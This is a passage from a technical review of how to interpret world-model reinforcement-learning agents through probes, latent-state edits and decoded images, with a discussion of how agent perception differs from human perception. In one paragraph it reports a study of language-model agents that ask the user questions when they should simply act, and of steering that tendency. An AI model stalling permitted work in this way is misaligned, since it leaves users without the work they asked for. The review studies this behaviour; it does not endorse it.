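| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
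| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the signal was usually lower in the new room than in familiar ones. This was true of DreamerV3's surprise and of disagreement within an ensemble of DreamerV3 models, which had an AUC of 0.21. Wen and colleagues explain that the models make sharp predictions about the new room because its walls are familiar. This fits the results on faulty sensors, since noise changes how the pixels look and a new arrangement of familiar walls does not. But an AUC of 0.10 would become 0.90 if the signal's sign were reversed, and the views of this particular room may simply have been easy to predict. One altered maze therefore isn't enough to rank the signals in general.

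Another experiment tested whether low confidence predicts larger prediction errors. Wen and colleagues generated 15 imagined steps from each of 480 real states and discarded the fifth of the steps in which LucidWM had the least confidence. On one task with image input, this removed 32% of the prediction error. Much of that reduction occurs because later steps are usually less accurate. In tests on three control tasks, discarding the last steps worked as well as discarding the lowest-confidence ones. When they compared only steps at the same depth, discarding by confidence still removed up to 23% of the error, so confidence contains some information beyond the length of the rollout.

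In demonstrations, doubt rose before each of 20 falls. In a single pair of runs in a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned back when its doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps, while the same agent without this rule took 362. Across the altered mazes, 143 of 145 such turns happened in rooms that had changed, which is better evidence that doubt rises in the right places.

However, doubt does not rise when an observation contradicts the prediction, because observations in LucidWM only add evidence. If the prediction has 8 units of evidence for "left" and the observation adds 8 units for "right", doubt falls from 0.2 to 0.11, even though the model is now undecided. The KL divergence would show this conflict clearly. An agent that monitored both measures could notice when it has little experience and when an observation contradicts its expectations.

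### Predictor, encoder or probe

Across these studies, imagined states often contain less usable information than states formed from observations. This loss isn't inevitable, since STARWM kept predictable attributes for 15 steps, and LeWM's LRC was still 99.9% after 30 steps when the model received CartPole's physical state.

The studies reach different conclusions about the cause, partly because they tested different things. LRC doesn't use a probe, so a probe can't be responsible for the low scores of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. The velocity experiment shows that the encoder was at fault in some cases. TD-MPC2's later errors occurred despite accurate velocities, which suggests that the predictor was also at fault. In NoisyShape, the training loss made DreamerV3's encoder store details that the predictor could not use. The driving and lunar-landing studies do not establish the cause because their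 probe and reward network were trained only on posterior states.

Two more measurements would largely settle whether the driving agent's imagined states lack information about obstacles or the original probe misreads it. The first would replay recorded actions in the world model, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did, so that each imagined state corresponds to a real frame for which the simulator's data show whether there is an obstacle. Applying the original probe to the posterior for that later frame would show what score a correct prediction should reach. The second would train a new probe on imagined states and test it on other episodes. If the new probe reached that score, the imagined states contained the information and the original probe had misread it. If it stayed near 0.71, the predictor had probably lost the information or stored it in a form that a probe of this size can't decode.

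## Tests of whether the agent acts on what the image shows

Even if a new probe showed that the driving agent's imagined states contain the obstacle, the car might still hit it, because a latent state can hold a fact that doesn't affect the agent's actions. To test whether the agent uses a fact, one has to change it in the latent state and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Readable information and used information

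In the earlier example of a ball behind one of two doors, imagine that the agent earns a reward for opening the door that hides the ball. Its latent state stores the probability that the ball is on the left twice, as $u$ and as $v$. The decoder reads $u$ and the policy reads $v$. Both numbers come from the same evidence, so they are equal in every ordinary episode, and the agent always opens the door where the decoded image shows the brighter ball. If someone changes $u$ from 0.7 to 0.3 without changing $v$, the brighter ball moves to the right in the decoded image, but the agent still opens the left door.

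Recordings of ordinary episodes can't reveal this, however many there are. For a small edit $\delta$ to a latent state $s$,

$$D(s+\delta) - D(s) \approx J_D\,\delta \qquad\qquad \pi(s+\delta) - \pi(s) \approx J_\pi\,\delta$$

where $D(s)$ is the decoded image, $\pi(s)$ the policy's action probabilities, and $J_D$ and $J_\pi$ their matrices of derivatives. The same edit can change the image a lot and the action not at all, or the reverse. Dreamer trains its decoder on pixels and its policy on reward, and neither loss requires the two networks to respond to the same directions.

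There is evidence of such a gap in agents built on language models. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies agents that ask the user a question when they should simply act. In all five model families, a probe could read this tendency at a layer well before the one where editing it changed what the agent did. In one model, Phi-4, editing at that later layer turned all 24 held-out questions into direct actions, while random edits at the same layer changed none.

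### How to run a latent-editing test

For the ball behind the door, the test has five steps.

1. Write down in advance what the agent should do if the fact changes. If the ball moves from left to right, it should open the right door.
2. Construct the edit. A simple choice is the difference between the average latent state when the agent has seen the ball roll right and the average when it has seen the ball roll left.
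3. Run the frozen agent up to the chosen moment, copy it, and add the edit to the copy's latent state once.
4. Decode both states and record both sets of action probabilities.
5. Let both agents continue for several steps with the same random numbers, because an edit can change the next output without lasting.

The edit in step 2 changes $u$ and $v$ together, so it tests whether the policy uses the ball's location at all. To test whether the policy uses the part of the latent state that the decoder reads, one can search for the smallest edit that turns the decoded image into a chosen image $o^*$:

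$$\min_\delta\ \|D(s+\delta) - o^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\delta\|^2$$

In the example, this search would change only $u$, and the agent would still open the left door.

In an RSSM, the edit should include the memory $h_t$. DreamerV3's policy takes $h_t$ and the posterior $z_t$ as input, so editing only the prior's draw $\hat z_t$ can't affect the next action. Editing only $z_t$ can fail because $h_t$ still contains the old belief. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes a similar problem in transformers, where edits to a single layer succeeded less often because unedited information from earlier time steps reached later layers. Editing a fact that the camera can't see also helps, because the next frame would contradict an edit to a visible ball.

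An edit can also damage the rest of the latent state. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reduces this risk in robot policies. A sparse autoencoder translates a hidden state $x$ into a list of features $f$, most of them zero, and back again, with some loss. The method changes a few features to get $f'$ and adds only the difference to the hidden state:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Dec}(f') - \mathrm{Dec}(f)$$

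Anything that the autoencoder failed to capture stays in $x'$ unchanged.

The usual control is a random edit of equal size, which shows how much any disturbance changes the action. This control is easy to beat in a large latent space because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any particular direction that the policy uses. With 256 entries, the cosine between them is typically only about 1/16. A harder control edits something irrelevant to the task, such as the wallpaper, and changes the decoded image at least as much as the edit being tested. The action should stay the same under this control.

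The size of the effect also needs a reference. One can run an episode in which the ball really did roll right, and call the resulting latent state $s_{\text{real}}$. If $\pi_R$ is the probability of opening the right door,

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\pi_R(s+\delta) - \pi_R(s)}{\pi_R(s_{\text{real}}) - \pi_R(s)}$$

If an agent opens the right door with probability 0.05 before the edit, 0.65 after it, and 0.95 when it has seen the ball roll right, the effect is 0.67.

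| Decoded image | Action | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes as intended | Changes to match | The policy uses the edited information |
| Changes as intended | Stays the same | The policy ignores it or reads another copy |
| Stays the same | Changes | The policy uses something the decoder doesn't draw |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The edit was too small or in the wrong place |

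### Edits to world models so far

Published experiments of this kind on world-model agents are rare, and the closest ones cover only part of the test.

The clearest result for actions comes from a transformer that gives a taxi directions through a street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) subtracted the feature for the taxi's true intersection, X, from the network's hidden state and added the feature for another intersection, T. The destination was one move from both X and T, but in different directions. After the edit, the network chose the move that would have been correct from T in 93.0% of 200 scenes, compared with 0.0% without an edit and 8.0% with the features of random intersections. The paper used the same 200 scenes to compare edit strengths, so 93.0% may be slightly too high, but that can't explain the 85-point gap between T and random intersections. The network works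 with symbols and has no image decoder, so only the action half of the test applies.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested whether a single edit to a model's hidden state keeps affecting its later predictions. Their recurrent model has a hidden state of 192 numbers and predicts how two discs move and collide. They edited the hidden state once, as if one disc had a different velocity, and then let the model predict 12 steps without observations. Edits restricted to four directions in the hidden space were enough to make the predictions follow the altered future. The method met their preregistered standard in two of three newly trained models, while random edits of equal size met it in none.

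Liu and Chen also tried to edit positions, but these edits failed the specificity controls, which check whether random edits or edits to the wrong disc work about as well. Velocity edits passed, but Liu and Chen had trained the model on altered trajectories as well as ordinary ones, which may have made it easier to edit. Their follow-up, *Compact but Moving* (2026), notes that an immediate change in output doesn't show that the model can sustain the altered future. No agent chooses actions in either half of this work.

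Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, edited a small DreamerV3 model of about 12 million parameters. A probe on the memory $h_t$ could tell whether the model's predictions had recently been poor. Its output closely followed a running count of surprising steps in which each step counts 5% less than the one after it. Aadithiyan then removed the component of $h_t$ along the probe's direction:

$$h_t' = h_t - (h_t \cdot v)\,v$$

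The probe's score fell by 0.586, while 50 random edits changed it by 0.001 on average. Replacing the component with its value from another real state, which avoids creating an artificial state, lowered the score by 0.761.

Aadithiyan concludes that the model uses this signal, but the immediate drop is almost guaranteed because the edit removes what the probe reads. Half of the effect remained ten steps later, which is more informative because it shows that the recurrent memory carries the signal forward. The edit also flipped 82% of decisions about whether to check a real observation, compared with 25% for random edits. But those decisions come from a threshold on the same probe, which Aadithiyan added to the model. The experiments used data collected with random actions and didn't test a trained policy.

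The edit had no clear effect on the accuracy of imagined rollouts or on how well the decoder reconstructed the next observation. Someone looking only at the decoder's output would therefore probably have missed a change that persisted in the memory for at least ten steps.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025), a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS interpretability workshop, looked for the parts of a trained DreamerV3 that store and act on memories. It used a differentiable search to find *circuits*, small subnetworks that can do the task when the rest of the network is switched off. The smallest circuit that retained full performance had 0.16% of the original parameters. The circuits emerged early in training.

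This is evidence about what the agent uses, because it comes from the agent's performance on its task rather than a probe's accuracy. It shows that a very small part of the network is sufficient, but it is weaker evidence that the complete agent relies on that part. Sobotka also found that applying the circuits as masks to undertrained agents improved them, so selecting parameters can itself make a network better at a task. Checking that the complete agent depends on a circuit requires removing only that circuit and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random parameters.

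Sobotka then used the circuits to modify the agent's behaviour with gradient-based edits, which succeeded 90% of the time on average. This rate is high for a recurrent agent and suggests that its memory is a practical place to intervene. But editing a model changes its behaviour from then on, whereas a latent edit changes one belief at one moment. One could connect these circuits with decoded images by editing a single remembered fact in $h_t$, decoding the state, and checking whether the agent acts on the new memory when the circuit is intact but not when it is removed.

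### What planning contributes in MuZero

A cruder way to test whether an agent uses its predictions is to remove them. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) did this with MuZero on eight tasks, including Go, Atari games and simulated robots. MuZero uses tree search to provide the policy network's training targets, to select the actions that generate training data, and to select actions after training. The researchers trained versions that used the search for only some of these purposes and scored them on a scale where 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full agent.

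| Use of the tree search | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| None, with targets from one step of lookahead | 46.7% |
| Learning targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning helps most during learning. Searches that looked only two steps ahead also did surprisingly well, even in Go.

By the time someone decodes a finished agent's search tree, the policy network may therefore have learned most of what the search could add. The decoded images would show futures that the agent did evaluate, but it might have made the same move without them. This is easy to check for a single decision, because the policy network ranks the moves before the search begins. If its top-ranked move is the one the search selects, the decoded futures didn't change the decision. They are worth examining when the two moves differ.

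Hamrick and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero that had to reconstruct observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour didn't change qualitatively. So a developer can probably get better pictures from MuZero without making it play much better or worse. The added accuracy may concern details that don't affect the policy, or the original model may already have been accurate enough for planning.

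### Strong Pong agents with weak world models

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents that learn behaviour from a world model's predictions: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. They then froze each world model and tested it separately from its agent.

In one test, a different policy, trained in the real game, played inside each world model for 512 steps, choosing its actions from the generated images. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's images, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. In TWISTER's, the ball and paddle collided incorrectly. In Simulus's, the ball reversed direction for no reason. STORM's images didn't change properly in response to the actions. When the agents' own policies played, the images were visually consistent.

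In another test, they used the agent's usual learning method to train a policy from scratch entirely inside each frozen model, then had the policy play real Pong. Scores range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
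| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from a single trained agent, and DreamerV3 wasn't strong at Pong to begin with. But the pattern held in most of 26 Atari games. The new policies scored lower in 22 or 23 games for DreamerV3, TWISTER and Simulus, and in all 26 for STORM. (Lu and colleagues left out DIAMOND because of the computing cost.)

Their explanation is that the model needs to be accurate only for behavior close to the current policy's. During normal training, the agent keeps playing the real game, and the new data corrects the model in the situations the policy has started to reach. To test this, they stopped these corrections by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. Performance fell for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, fell less for TWISTER, and did not fall for Simulus, while STORM's results had no steady trend. The explanation therefore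 accounts for only part of the gap.

The consistent images from the agents' own policies are the most awkward finding for someone who inspects an agent through its predictions. The natural way to inspect an agent is to decode what it expects under its own policy, but that is where the model has had the most training. A supervisor who asks what would happen if the robot turned left instead may get a much less reliable picture. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found a related problem in control tasks, where high reward occurred alongside poor latent prediction.

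The failures are weaker evidence about what information the agents have while they play. DreamerV3 chooses its next action from a state that includes the latest real frame, so its policy can have a good estimate of the ball's position even when the ball vanishes from a long imagined game. DIAMOND's policy takes images as input, and in the real game those images show the real ball.

Lu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the policy had nothing but the generated images to learn from. They trained new world models with an extra penalty for errors in the region around the ball:

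$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ball}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p\,(x_p - \hat x_p)^2}{\max\big(1, \sum_p m_p\big)}$$

Here $x_p$ and $\hat x_p$ are the true and generated pixel values, and $m_p$ is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the ball's area gives the ball enough weight despite its small size. For four of the five models, policies trained on the new images scored between 5.8 and 12.0 points higher in the real game than policies trained on images from otherwise identical models. STORM's score stayed at −21, because its main fault was its response to actions, which a sharper ball doesn't fix. For the other four, changing the images changed the learned behaviour, although all the policies still lost on average.

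An agent can also have a good world model but a bad policy. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* trained DreamerV3-type agents on a sequence of tasks. The world models still predicted the rewards of the old tasks, but the policies no longer performed those tasks. Letting the policy imitate the best quarter of its imagined attempts at old tasks restored the lost skill. Decoded images from such an agent could show a correct route to the goal that the agent wouldn't take.

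### Showing people the state that the agent expected

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used decoded images to explain an agent's mistakes to people without AI expertise. When a user asks why the agent didn't take some other action, the method shows how the surroundings would have had to look for the agent to prefer that action.

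The method adds a *reverse world model* to DreamerV3. The user names the action $a_t$ that the agent should have taken, and the ordinary world model predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$. The reverse model then estimates which earlier state $s_t$ could have led to $s_{t+1}$ through that action, and a decoder turns that state into an image. Singh and colleagues train the reverse model on the agent's recorded experience in reverse order.

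The researchers built a game in which an agent has to make coffee from odd ingredients such as lava, and trained four agents in fixed layouts so that even small changes would confuse them. Then they removed, moved or blocked an object in each layout and recorded what the agents did. They showed 70 people the recordings, with four still images from each. For 37 of the participants, each still came with a generated image of what the agent had expected. Participants identified the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess would be right 6% of the time.

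| Change | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was statistically significant for each change. People who saw the generated images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and they took about as long as the others.

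These results show that the images helped people find what had changed in the kitchen, but not that the images accurately represented what the agent expected. Each agent had trained in one fixed layout, so an image of its expectations would mostly resemble that layout, and comparing it with the current scene would reveal the change. A screenshot of the original kitchen, which contains no information from inside the agent, might have helped just as much, but the control group wasn't given one.

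The method also doesn't ask the policy what it would do in the generated state. By Bayes' rule, the distribution that the reverse model learns is

$$p(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)\ \propto\ p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi_{\text{data}}(a_t \mid s_t)\;d(s_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is how often the agent took that action in that state during training and $d$ is how common the state was. The policy does influence the result through $\pi_{\text{data}}$, but a common state can outweigh it. Suppose two states lead equally reliably to $s_{t+1}$. One made up 50% of the training data and the agent took the action there 10% of the time. The other made up 5%, and the agent took the action there 90% of the time. Their weights are 0.050 and 0.045, so the reverse model slightly favours the state in which the agent would usually do something else.

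In this study, the explanations were probably close to the truth, because the agents had learned to make coffee in the original layouts and failed after the researchers changed the layouts. The participants' answers add little to that evidence, and their greater trust adds nothing, since a convincing but false explanation could also raise trust.

A direct check is to feed the generated image to the agent and see whether its policy chooses the action in question. A stronger check is to rearrange the kitchen to match the image and run the agent, which would also test Singh and colleagues' hypothesis that users could control an agent this way. To test whether the images help people understand the agent, researchers could ask participants to predict what it will do in a new layout and compare their answers with what it does. Giving some participants images from a different agent would show whether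 an explanation has to come from the agent being predicted to be useful.

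## How an agent's perceptual content differs from human perception

An agent's latent state contains mainly information that helped reduce the training loss. It can lack the one object that a person would watch and still include the pattern on the wall behind it. A decoded image can therefore easily mislead a viewer into assuming that the agent perceives the scene much as a person would, only less sharply.

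### Content and experience

The *perceptual content* of a latent state is what the state represents about the agent's surroundings. If a state represents that a ball is behind the left door, it should vary with the ball's location, which probes can test. The agent should also use the state as information about that location, which latent edits can test. Finally, it should be possible for the state to be wrong, and a simulator's records can show when it is.

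None of these tests checks for experience. Few people would say that a thermostat feels warm, yet its sensor passes every test because its reading varies with the room's temperature, switches the heating on and off, and is wrong when someone puts a lamp next to it.

Whether any AI system has experiences is a much harder question. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reviews the leading theories of consciousness and the best-known arguments for and against conscious AI in the near future, and concludes that none of them brings us much closer to an answer. Researchers can study an agent's perceptual content without answering this question. They can establish, for example, that an agent has lost track of a ball. A sharp decoded image isn't evidence of experience, since in most agents the image exists only because somebody ran the decoder.

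### What each training loss leaves out

Kim restates the standard POMDP result that an agent with an exact belief state and knowledge of the environment's rules can predict future observations and work out the best actions for any reward that depends on the hidden state. In theory, then, the same state would serve for catching a ball and for dusting the shelves. But trained agents have limited capacity, so what they store depends on the loss.

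A squared pixel loss counts every pixel equally. In a 64-by-64 image, a ball of 2 by 2 pixels covers 4 of 4,096 pixels, or 0.1%. If the ball differs from its background by 1, the full brightness range, leaving it out adds 4 to the squared error. Leaving out a poster of 20 by 20 pixels that differs from the wall by only 0.2 adds 400 × 0.2² = 16. The loss therefore penalizes missing the faint poster four times as much as missing the ball, even though the ball decides the game. A person playing the same game at ten times the resolution sees a ball 20 pixels wide and follows it with their eyes.

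Uncertainty about the ball's position makes the ball affect the loss even less. If the model's memory narrows the position to ten equally likely places that don't overlap, the best decoder draws a ball at 10% brightness in each place, with an expected error of 3.6. Drawing no ball gives an error of 4. So a rough idea of where the ball is, which would help a player a great deal, reduces the loss by only 0.4. Drawing one full ball in one of the ten places would give an expected error of 7.2, which is worse than drawing nothing.

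A value-equivalent model such as MuZero has different priorities. Ideally, two situations $s$ and $s'$ can share a latent state whenever

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t+k} \mid s, a_{t:t+k-1}] = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+k} \mid s', a_{t:t+k-1}] \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and every sequence of actions.}$$

Suppose a robot earns a reward for fetching coffee and no penalty for knocking over a vase. If the vase never slows the robot down, it doesn't affect the rewards, so the robot's state doesn't need to include it, even though the robot's owner would notice it at once. Two situations that look completely different can also share a state. If falling into a pit and being caught by a ghost both end a game with the same score, one code for "game over" is enough, and a decoder trained with squared error would turn that code into a blend of a pit and a ghost.

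Conversely, two frames that differ only by a small key icon in the corner need different states if the key opens the exit. Distances between latent states can therefore differ greatly from distances between images, as de Vries and colleagues saw in their plots of MuZero.

A model can leave out the vase and still satisfy the equation, but it doesn't have to. A network with spare capacity may store information about the vase, so only a probe or a decoder can show whether a particular agent does.

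A JEPA's loss compares a predicted code with the encoding of what followed, so anything unpredictable in the code adds to the error. Suppose one entry of the code is +1 when a lamp is on and −1 when it is off, and the lamp flickers at random in every frame. The best prediction is 0, which is wrong by 1 every time. The predictor can't reduce this error, but the encoder can remove it by not recording the lamp.

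Now suppose the entry records whether a die on the table shows an odd or an even number, and someone rolls it once every 100 frames. Each roll is just as unpredictable, but the die then lies still and the entry is easy to predict until the next roll, so its average error is only 0.01 per frame. The loss therefore tends to remove details that keep changing at random, while a surprising event with lasting results can stay. A sudden flash often draws people's eyes, so if the lamp flashes irregularly to warn of a fault, a JEPA may leave out what an operator would look at first.

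| Detail in the scene | Pixel loss | Value-equivalent loss | JEPA loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large poster that never matters | Favours keeping it | Permits dropping it | Permits keeping it, since it is predictable |
| Tiny ball that decides the game | Gives it little weight | Favours keeping it | Permits keeping it if its path is predictable |
| Lamp that flickers at random | Favours keeping it if it is large | Permits dropping it | Favours dropping it |
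| Vase that doesn't affect the reward | Favours keeping it if it is large | Permits dropping it | Permits keeping it |

Training data can also make an agent's perceptual content differ from a person's. Kim points out that a model trained only to predict recorded events can learn which things happen together without learning what would happen under a different action. Suppose a model learns from videos of careful drivers, without any record of the drivers' actions. Whenever a pedestrian steps into the road, the car slows down. The model may learn this as a fact about streets, so that a decoded prediction shows the car stopping by itself. A person who watched the same videos would know that the driver had braked.

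These departures result from what the agent was trained on. They differ from plain mistakes, such as a wrong velocity or an object that changes colour during a rollout, which better training under the same loss could reduce.

### Useful predictions that aren't realistic

All these losses reward accurate prediction or reconstruction of something. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, removed this requirement and trained agents only on the reward from their task. But they let the agents see the real environment only some of the time. In each frame, the policy received the true observation with probability $p$, which they call the peek probability. Otherwise it received the output of an internal model $M$:

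$$\tilde o_{t+1} = \begin{cases} o_{t+1} & \text{with probability } p \\ M(\tilde o_t, a_t) & \text{with probability } 1 - p \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde o_t$ is whatever the policy received in the previous frame, real or generated. The policy received no signal indicating which it was. Training adjusted the policy and the model together to increase reward, so the model's output had to be useful to the policy but didn't have to match the missing frame.

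| Task | What the policy receives | Real frames | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Positions and velocities | 10% | Solves the task |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Positions and velocities | 5% | Solves it about half the time |
| Car racing | Compressed game images | 30% | Can still drive around the track |

At 10%, the agent gets a real observation once every ten frames on average and has to bridge the gaps with its model.

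To explain why a wrong model can be good enough, Freeman and colleagues use the easier task of keeping a pole upright once it is standing. One can pick a random model of the pole and find a controller that stabilises it. That controller will also stabilise the real pole for a wide variety of wrong models.

A version with one number shows why. Suppose the pole's tilt grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step if nobody intervenes, and the controller subtracts $k$ times the current tilt:

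$$\theta_{t+1} = 1.2\,\theta_t - k\,\theta_t$$

The pole settles if $1.2 - k$ is between −1 and 1. An agent that wrongly believes the factor to be 1.6 would choose $k = 1.6$, which in its model cancels the tilt in one step. On the real pole, each step multiplies the tilt by −0.4, so it still shrinks quickly. But without control, a tilt of 1 degree would grow to 2.5 degrees in five steps, while the agent's model predicts 10.5 degrees. Anyone who decoded that forecast would see a serious error, even though the agent balances the pole well.

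Swinging the pole up is harder, and no linear controller can do it. To find out what the model had learned about this task, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the model and then moved them to the real environment. In one case, the best policy balanced the pole at a tilt inside the model, but in the real environment it swung the pole up and kept it there for a while before it fell. Freeman and colleagues explain that the model had learned the swing because the original policy needed the model for that part, whereas it needed only an occasional look at the real pole to keep it balanced.

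These models could be better for training new policies in this way than a model of the same size (120 hidden units) that Freeman and colleagues had trained explicitly to predict the next observation. The advantage disappeared when they made the explicitly trained model ten times as wide. A small model may therefore benefit from leaving out the parts of the world that the policy can handle without it.

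The model also learned the dynamics only when the policy needed its predictions. If the policy saw real frames often enough, it could solve the cart-pole task without good ones.

Freeman and colleagues then used a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid. When the agent moves right, everything in its view should shift one cell to the left, and the agent has to guess only the new column on the right. A typical model they examined used a convolutional network, which applies the same rule everywhere in the grid. It reliably predicted the corresponding shift for moves right and down but not for moves left and up, which was enough for the task.

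Freeman and colleagues also tried a fully connected network with 10,650 parameters, compared with 1,201 for the convolutional one. It could have represented the correct shifts more closely, but its outputs were impossible to interpret. Policies that used it still scored almost as well. The researchers compare its output to the hidden state of a recurrent network, which a policy can use even though people can't read it. The output has the same format as a view of the grid, so people can look at it without a decoder, but the apples and fires in it don't show where the agent expects apples and fires to be.

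In the racing game, a separately trained autoencoder compressed each frame, and its decoder could turn the model's predictions into images. When the agent received real frames only 10% of the time, the decoded predictions showed small movements of the car relative to the road and some of the upcoming curves. After a long gap without real frames, the model predicted a turn that wasn't there, and the next real frame corrected it. The predictions also tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was visible or predicted. This may have done little harm, since a straight road looks much the same from one moment to the next.

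These images are more informative than most visualizations because the policy acts on the same vectors that the decoder turns into images. But they don't show which differences from reality affect the policy's actions. A simple test is to replace a generated observation with the real one from the same moment and compare the policy's actions. If the action stays the same, the unrealistic part of the prediction didn't affect the decision.

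### Directing the model towards what the policy uses

In Freeman and colleagues' work, the reward alone shaped the model's predictions. A less drastic approach keeps a loss for predicting images but gives more weight to the parts that affect the agent's choices. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber use the agent's own policy to find those parts. They combine gradient-based interpretability, which measures how strongly the policy's output responds to small changes in its input, with a pretrained image-segmentation network and adversarial learning.

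The basic idea of weighting can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_p w_p\,(x_p - \hat x_p)^2$$

where $x_p$ and $\hat x_p$ are the true and predicted values of pixel $p$, and $w_p$ is larger where the policy is more sensitive. For the 2-by-2 ball to have as much total weight as the rest of the image, each of its pixels would have to count about 1,000 times as much as a background pixel. Dividing the image into segments could help here, because a policy may respond strongly to one edge of an object and hardly at all to the rest of it, and the whole object can then get the same weight.

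Hutson and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing ones at reducing the effect of distractions. An agent trained this way should also be easier to inspect, because its decoded images would be most accurate where accuracy affects its actions. But while a blurred area in an ordinary decoded image may show uncertainty, here it may only show that the policy wasn't sensitive to that area.

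If a policy hasn't yet learned that a warning light matters, it won't respond to the light, so the loss will give the light little weight. The model may then never store the light, in which case the policy can't learn to use it. Exploration or a minimum weight for every pixel would reduce this risk.

Several agents from 2026 address the same problem but use other criteria for what matters. Lu and colleagues gave the ball in Pong its own term in the loss, so the designers chose what mattered. This works if they know all the important objects in advance. STARWM selects parts of the image that help to infer the agent's own action, which suits the object the agent controls but might neglect a pedestrian who moves independently. R2-Dreamer drops the pixel loss and gives no object special treatment, and it still did well when the important objects were tiny. These choices give the latent state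 different content for the same scene, so an inspector needs to know how the agent was trained before concluding anything from an object's absence.

### Pictures of a robot's expectations

In *Synthetic Phenomenology*, which predates these agents, Chrisley and Parthemore proposed using a machine's expectations to depict perceptual content. They chose depictions because language can't fully specify some of what people experience. For example, people can see differences between shades of green that they have no words for. Philosophers call this kind of content *non-conceptual*. They proposed generating the depictions with a robot that perceives and acts. The robot serves as a model of a hypothetical organism, and the depictions specify what that organism would experience. Chrisley and Parthemore didn't claim that the robot itself has experiences.

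A later paper by Chrisley, also called *Synthetic Phenomenology*, distinguishes two meanings of the term. It can mean describing the phenomenal states that a machine has or models, or using a machine to help specify phenomenal states, whether they belong to a machine or a living being. Decoding a world model resembles the first, except that it describes what a state represents and makes no claim about experience.

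Calì (2022), in *Philosophical, Experimental and Synthetic Phenomenology*, describes how the robot worked. It was an Aibo ERS-7, a robot dog, with a model called SEER-3. The robot stood still and scanned a room by moving its head, and its vision was sharpest at the centre of its gaze. It maintained expectations about what it would sense after a given head movement, and checked new input against them. SEER-3 turned these expectations into a map. If the robot expected to find a certain colour after turning its head by $x$ degrees horizontally and $y$ degrees vertically, the program put a mark for that colour at position $(x, y)$. Ignoring the differences in sharpness, one could write this as

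$$I(x, y) = \text{the colour expected after turning the head by } (x, y).$$

The robot needed only a prediction for each possible movement, not a stored picture, and the program arranged these predictions as an image. One could do something similar with a world model by running the dynamics predictor once for each possible camera movement and decoding only the centre of each predicted view. The resulting image would show what the agent expects to see if it looks around, whereas an ordinary decoded image shows what it expects to see after the one action it has chosen.

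Chrisley and Parthemore point out that a depiction can specify content in two ways. It can *evoke* the content, by reproducing it in the viewer, or *refer* to it, as a weather map uses colours to refer to temperatures. A reader can understand the red part of the map without feeling warm, provided they have the legend.

The distinction between evocation and reference helps in interpreting the ghost images that squared-error decoders produce. In the two-door image, one ball appears at 70% brightness behind the left door and another at 30% behind the right. This is misleading as an evocation, because the viewer sees two translucent balls, which the agent doesn't expect. It can still be exactly right as a reference if the viewer knows that brightness stands for probability. Most decoded images in papers appear without a legend, which encourages readers to treat them as evocations.

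Calì suggests replacing the theory of perception behind SEER-3, because movement accompanies changes in how things appear but doesn't determine how they appear. Calì also objects to Aleksander and Morton's architecture for machine consciousness, in which a memory module supplements what the perceptual module takes in. People see a partly covered object as continuing behind the one that covers it, an effect called *amodal completion*. Experiments show that it doesn't depend on what observers remember, know or expect, so Calì thinks Aleksander and Morton should revise the role of memory in their design.

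These objections concern human perception. An RSSM differs because its posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$ always depends on the memory $h_t$. If the memory strongly predicts a complete cup behind a box, that prediction can affect the state even when the visible part of the cup suggests that it is broken. The encoder in Ha and Schmidhuber's agent is closer to the perception Calì describes, since it computes $z$ from the current frame alone. Anything it fills in comes from training, not from the agent's memory of the episode.

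### The same scene for different perceivers

There is also no single human view to compare an agent with. According to *predictive processing*, a theory of the brain, perception starts from predictions, which the senses then correct. People with different histories make different predictions, so they can perceive the same scene differently.

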